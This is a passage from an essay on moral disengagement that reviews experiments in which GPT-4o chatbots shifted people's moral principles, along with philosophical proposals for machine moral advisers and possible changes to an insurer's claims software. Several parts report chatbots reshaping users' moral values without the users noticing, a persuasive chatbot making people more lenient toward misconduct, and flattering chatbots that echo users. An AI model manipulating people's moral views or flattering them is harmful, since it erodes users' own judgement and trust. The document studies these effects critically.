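*Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports a smaller average effect, of 0.13 standard deviations, and in one of its studies the oath made people more dishonest. An oath may work because someone who lies after taking it has also broken their word, and so has a second reason to feel guilty. It might equally work by making people think the researchers are watching for lies. Under either explanation, the effect may not carry over to a workplace. An employee who had to repeat a promise to pay every valid claim sixty times a day might soon treat it as a formality.

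### Chatbots that shift moral principles

Unlike a reminder, a chatbot can answer a particular excuse. However, the most thorough experiments on chatbots and morality had a different aim. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots on GPT-4o to test whether they could change people's moral principles. One chatbot reasoned from duties, such as not harming people even when the harm would bring benefits (deontology). The other favoured whatever would produce the most well-being overall (utilitarianism).

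In the first study, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas on their own. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the two chatbots and then judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas once more without help.

Half of the dilemmas involved a harmful act that would do more good than harm, so the two principles conflicted. In the other half, the benefits were too small to justify the harm, so both principles opposed it. This design makes it possible to estimate each inclination separately. Suppose that someone judges by outcomes with probability *U*, and otherwise follows the rule against harm with probability *D*. They should reject harm in the following shares of the dilemmas:

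- *U* + (1 − *U*)*D* when the benefits are small
- (1 − *U*)*D* when the benefits are large

Subtracting the second share from the first gives *U*. Dividing the second share by 1 − *U* then gives *D*. For example, a person who rejects harm in nine of the ten dilemmas with small benefits and in four of the ten with large benefits has a *U* of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and a *D* of 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. (The method breaks down for someone who always follows outcomes, because 1 − *U* is then zero. The researchers had to exclude a few such people.)

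Each chatbot moved people towards its own principle. Right after the discussions, the group that talked to the duty-based chatbot had a stronger duty-based inclination than the other group, by 0.90 standard deviations, and the group that talked to the outcome-based chatbot had a stronger outcome-based inclination, by 0.98. Two weeks later, these differences had shrunk to 0.53 and 0.73. If the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen person from the duty-based group would then have a stronger duty-based inclination than a randomly chosen person from the outcome-based group about 65% of the time. The person from the outcome-based group would have the stronger outcome-based inclination about 70% of the time.

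The first study compared the two chatbots only with each other, but a second study of 274 Americans included people who judged the dilemmas alone. Compared with these people, the duty-based chatbot raised the duty-based inclination by 0.77 standard deviations, and the outcome-based chatbot raised the outcome-based inclination by 0.67. These are large effects for a conversation. But participants in the first study answered the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered a conclusion about a particular dilemma without changing their principles.

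The second study gives some evidence that the chatbots' influence extended to issues participants had not discussed with them. Participants rated 11 imaginary local policies, including abortion rights, compulsory vaccination, gun restrictions and harsher interrogation of terrorists. Lyu and colleagues estimated how far the chatbots had changed these ratings by changing people's moral inclinations. A stronger duty-based inclination made people less willing to vote for each of the 11 policies, even though the policies appeal to different political camps. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that people who think about duties worry more about wrongs they commit by acting than about wrongs they allow by leaving things as they are. The outcome-based chatbot did not significantly change ratings in this way. The estimates cover only changes that came through moral inclinations, so they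 do not establish that overall support for the policies fell.

### Changing principles and living up to them

A chatbot can close the gap between what people believe and what they do by changing either one, but only a change in what they do would help the policyholder with the flooded kitchen.

Suppose the outcome-based chatbot convinces the claims handler that lower premiums for thousands of families outweigh one ruined kitchen. The handler can then refuse the valid claim without disengaging, because the refusal no longer breaks their standards. A questionnaire about how often they needed excuses might record this as an improvement. The duty-based chatbot might strengthen the handler's belief that a company must pay what it owes. But the handler already held that belief, and could keep it while thinking that the claims program had made the decision or that the household would manage.

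A chatbot can also shift moral judgements in an unwelcome direction. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, people rated the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above the midpoint of the nine-point scale and for strictness if it was below. Average ratings of the acts that people had thought worst fell from 7.48 to 6.98 after the discussion, and to 6.81 two weeks later. Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people repeat them, which could explain the fall. The scenarios used for comparison had less room to drift because they started near the middle, at 5.58. The researchers report that further analyses ruled this explanation out. If they are right, a short chat can make people more comfortable with conduct they had condemned, as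 someone looking for an excuse would want.

No published trial appears to have tested a chatbot designed to reduce moral disengagement, but two recent projects are related. *Supporting Bystander Intervention Through Conversational AI* (2026) tests a chatbot that helps undergraduates practise stepping in when they see someone in a harmful situation. It aims to help people act on standards they already hold, but it addresses their reluctance to intervene, not excuses for harm they have done themselves. *Bridging ancient wisdom and cognitive engagement* compared a chatbot that taught classical philosophical texts with ordinary reading. Average quiz scores were almost the same (6.60 and 6.55), and both were higher than in a control group (5.10). People can therefore learn moral ideas from a chatbot, but quiz scores don't measure whether they behave any better.

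In a direct trial, people would first say that a profitable act was wrong. A chatbot would then respond to their excuses for it, and researchers would check what they did and whether they still thought the act was wrong.

### Proposals for a machine moral adviser

Philosophers have proposed machines whose main purpose is to improve moral decisions. In 2018, Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu described an "artificial moral advisor". Users would enter their principles and values, and it would work out which choice best fits those principles and values, without bias or any stake in the result. It would directly address the problem Bandura described, because it would compare people's conduct with their own standards. If the claims handler had entered the principle that companies should pay what they owe, the adviser could point out that the policy covers burst pipes and that refusing the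 claim would break this principle.

Francisco Lara, who developed a related proposal with Jan Deckers, objects that advisers that supply answers do too little to improve people's ability to decide for themselves. Lara prefers a Socratic assistant, which would ask users for evidence, help them notice unclear ideas and faulty arguments, and leave the conclusion to them. If the handler said that refusals keep premiums down, the assistant might ask whether they would accept that argument from an insurer that had refused their own valid claim.

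Both proposals depend on the machine recognising excuses. Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser starts from the user's values, but people don't label their excuses as such. A handler might sincerely tell it that keeping premiums low is a moral priority, and it would then treat a moral justification as a principle. Lara's assistant could question that priority, but it is meant to stay neutral, and neutral replies can also serve as excuses, as in the case of the chatbot that comforted a cheating partner. If the assistant never said the company owed the money, the handler might think the question was open.

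An adviser could partly reduce moral disengagement by recording people's principles before they are tempted. If someone stated a principle in January, the adviser could hold them to it in June, when a bonus is at stake. This would not help people whose views had changed for good reasons in the meantime, unless the adviser also let them explain why.

The first objection to moral advisers is that people who rely on them will lose moral skill. Someone who consults a machine about every difficult claim gets less practice at noticing what matters, weighing it and living with the decision. If the program is then unavailable or wrong, they may judge worse on their own than if they had never used it. No experiment covered here has followed users long enough to test this. The objection is stronger against Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser than against Lara's, which is supposed to exercise the user's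 reasoning.

More practice in moral reasoning may not make people behave better, though. Kavussanu and colleagues describe an online course in which athletes worked through moral dilemmas about sport. To the researchers' surprise, the athletes' attitudes to doping became more favourable. Considering arguments on both sides may have given them new justifications. A Socratic assistant could similarly help a handler with a weak excuse find stronger ones.

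A second objection concerns whose values the machine would teach. Mensch and Ochasi draw on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who argued that people from rival moral traditions often cannot settle their disagreements because they reason from such different starting points. They think a system that blends huge amounts of text will tend towards a relativism that conflicts with its user's tradition. Users may also hand over their moral responsibility to developers whose beliefs they do not share. Mensch and Ochasi were troubled by the word "our" in a response they received from ChatGPT in August 2023, which described people trying to develop AI in ways that "align with our values".

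Lyu and colleagues provide evidence that this worry is realistic, since two chatbots built on the same model pushed people in different directions according to the researchers' instructions. They call this risk "moral engineering", and users may not notice it. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, participants found the persuasive chatbot no more or less convincing than one that made small talk. This is weak evidence that they were unaware of the persuasion, because nobody asked them directly whether the chatbot had tried to change their minds.

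An adviser that started from each user's own values would avoid imposing a developer's morality, but it would come closer to the flattering chatbots that already agree more with users they have a lot of information about. This seems to me the hardest problem for the proposals, because an adviser can correct a user's values only by using standards from somewhere else.

A third objection is that people might let advisory systems make their moral judgments for them. Krügel and colleagues suggested that people use moral advice as an easy way out of a dilemma. They think chatbots make this existing weakness worse because advice is now so easy to get, and they recommend teaching people both ethical and digital literacy.

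Bandura's theory explains why an adviser could do damage even when its advice is correct. Self-sanctions work only if people judge their own conduct. Someone who waits for an advisory system's assessment before feeling guilty has displaced that judgement onto the system, even when the assessment is right. They would then have little protection if its advice permitted something wrong. Some reliance on others is not a sign of a failing conscience, since people already rely on priests, friends and colleagues in a similar way. But a priest or friend may refuse to judge, whereas a commercial chatbot is always available and its developer gains when users return.

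### Changes to the advisory system

An insurer could also change the software that advises its employees instead of trying to change their principles. The table lists five measures that follow from Bandura's theory or from the experiments with advice, and shows how well researchers have tested them.

| Measure | How the claims program might apply it | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Name those affected | Put the policyholder's name and account of the flood first | Indirectly supported |
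| Ask for reasons first | Have the employee record a view of the claim before the recommendation appears | Untested |
| Leave real discretion | Let the employee pay against the recommendation without a penalty | Tested in simulated work |
| Name the responsible person | Show the employee's name as the one deciding the claim | Indirectly supported |
| Prohibit specific acts | State that nobody may refuse a claim the policy covers | Tested on AI models, indirectly supported for people |

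**Naming those affected.** Supervisors in Bandura's shock experiment gave milder shocks to people described in human terms, and users of analytics software dehumanised the people in a data set less when they had more detailed information about them. Neither result shows that a name on the screen would stop someone from following a harmful recommendation. In the hotel simulation, participants knew Maria Parsons's name and what the hotel owed her, and some still refused the refund. A name may also reveal a policyholder's ethnic background, which an organisation could use to discriminate, as the Dutch tax authority did with nationality. Details relevant to the claim, such as how long the household has been without a kitchen, are safer.

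An advisory program could ask employees for their own decision and reasons before it gives advice. An employee who had written "valid, the policy covers burst pipes" would find it harder to believe later that the program had made the decision. The note would also let an auditor distinguish employees whom the program had persuaded from those who overrode their own judgement. Conlon and Schwardmann had participants state a leaning before they talked to a chatbot, and Wolff had participants decide before they read advice. Neither compared them with people who had not committed themselves first, so the effect of committing first is unknown. It could backfire, since an employee who had written down a poor reason for refusing might feel obliged to defend it.

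**Leaving people real discretion** is the measure with the most direct support. Participants in the hotel simulation cheated guests more often when their manager played down their freedom, though the manager's wording may explain part of this. In the drone experiment, people felt as responsible with two usable actions as with six. Faas and colleagues conclude from this that designers may remove options that would not work, provided that a meaningful choice remains. They warn that a company could exploit this by leaving one sensible option and one useless one.

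Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act deals with human oversight of high-risk AI systems, and an organisation could try to satisfy such a duty by having someone click "approve". Faas and colleagues argue that this pseudo-choice should not count. On the account of responsibility they use, an overseer must understand what is going wrong and be able to affect the result. They also ask whether the law should require a human overseer at all when the system works best if that person has no meaningful choice. In that case, an insurer would do better to say openly that the program decides, and to name the managers responsible for it, than to employ someone to take the blame.

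**Naming the responsible person.** Supervisors who set shocks alone punished people less than those who shared the decision, which suggests that making one person plainly responsible helps. The failed studies of signatures do not contradict this, because Kristal and colleagues compared signing at the top of a form with signing at the bottom and did not test whether a signature is better than none. The die-rolling experiments are more discouraging, because participants kept most of the responsibility for themselves and lied anyway. Showing an employee's name on the screen would also be unfair if the insurer penalised that employee for disagreeing with the program. Faas and colleagues recommend telling overseers clearly where their responsibility begins and ends, partly so that organisations cannot use them as scapegoats.

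**Prohibiting specific acts.** Most of the evidence comes from AI models. In a dice task, a well-placed ban on false reports restrained newer models when milder reminders failed. People may also respond to precision, since managers were less willing to approve a risky AI system when they saw a score and an exact limit. Zickfeld and colleagues found that the wording of an oath matters too, but they did not establish that a specific promise works better than a general one.

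A specific ban is harder to evade with a euphemism than a general principle. In an insurance company, "Do not refuse a claim that the policy covers" is harder to reinterpret than "Treat customers fairly". But an employee who wanted to save the company money could still delay a valid claim for months, or ask for documents that a household had lost in a flood, and point out that no rule forbids it.
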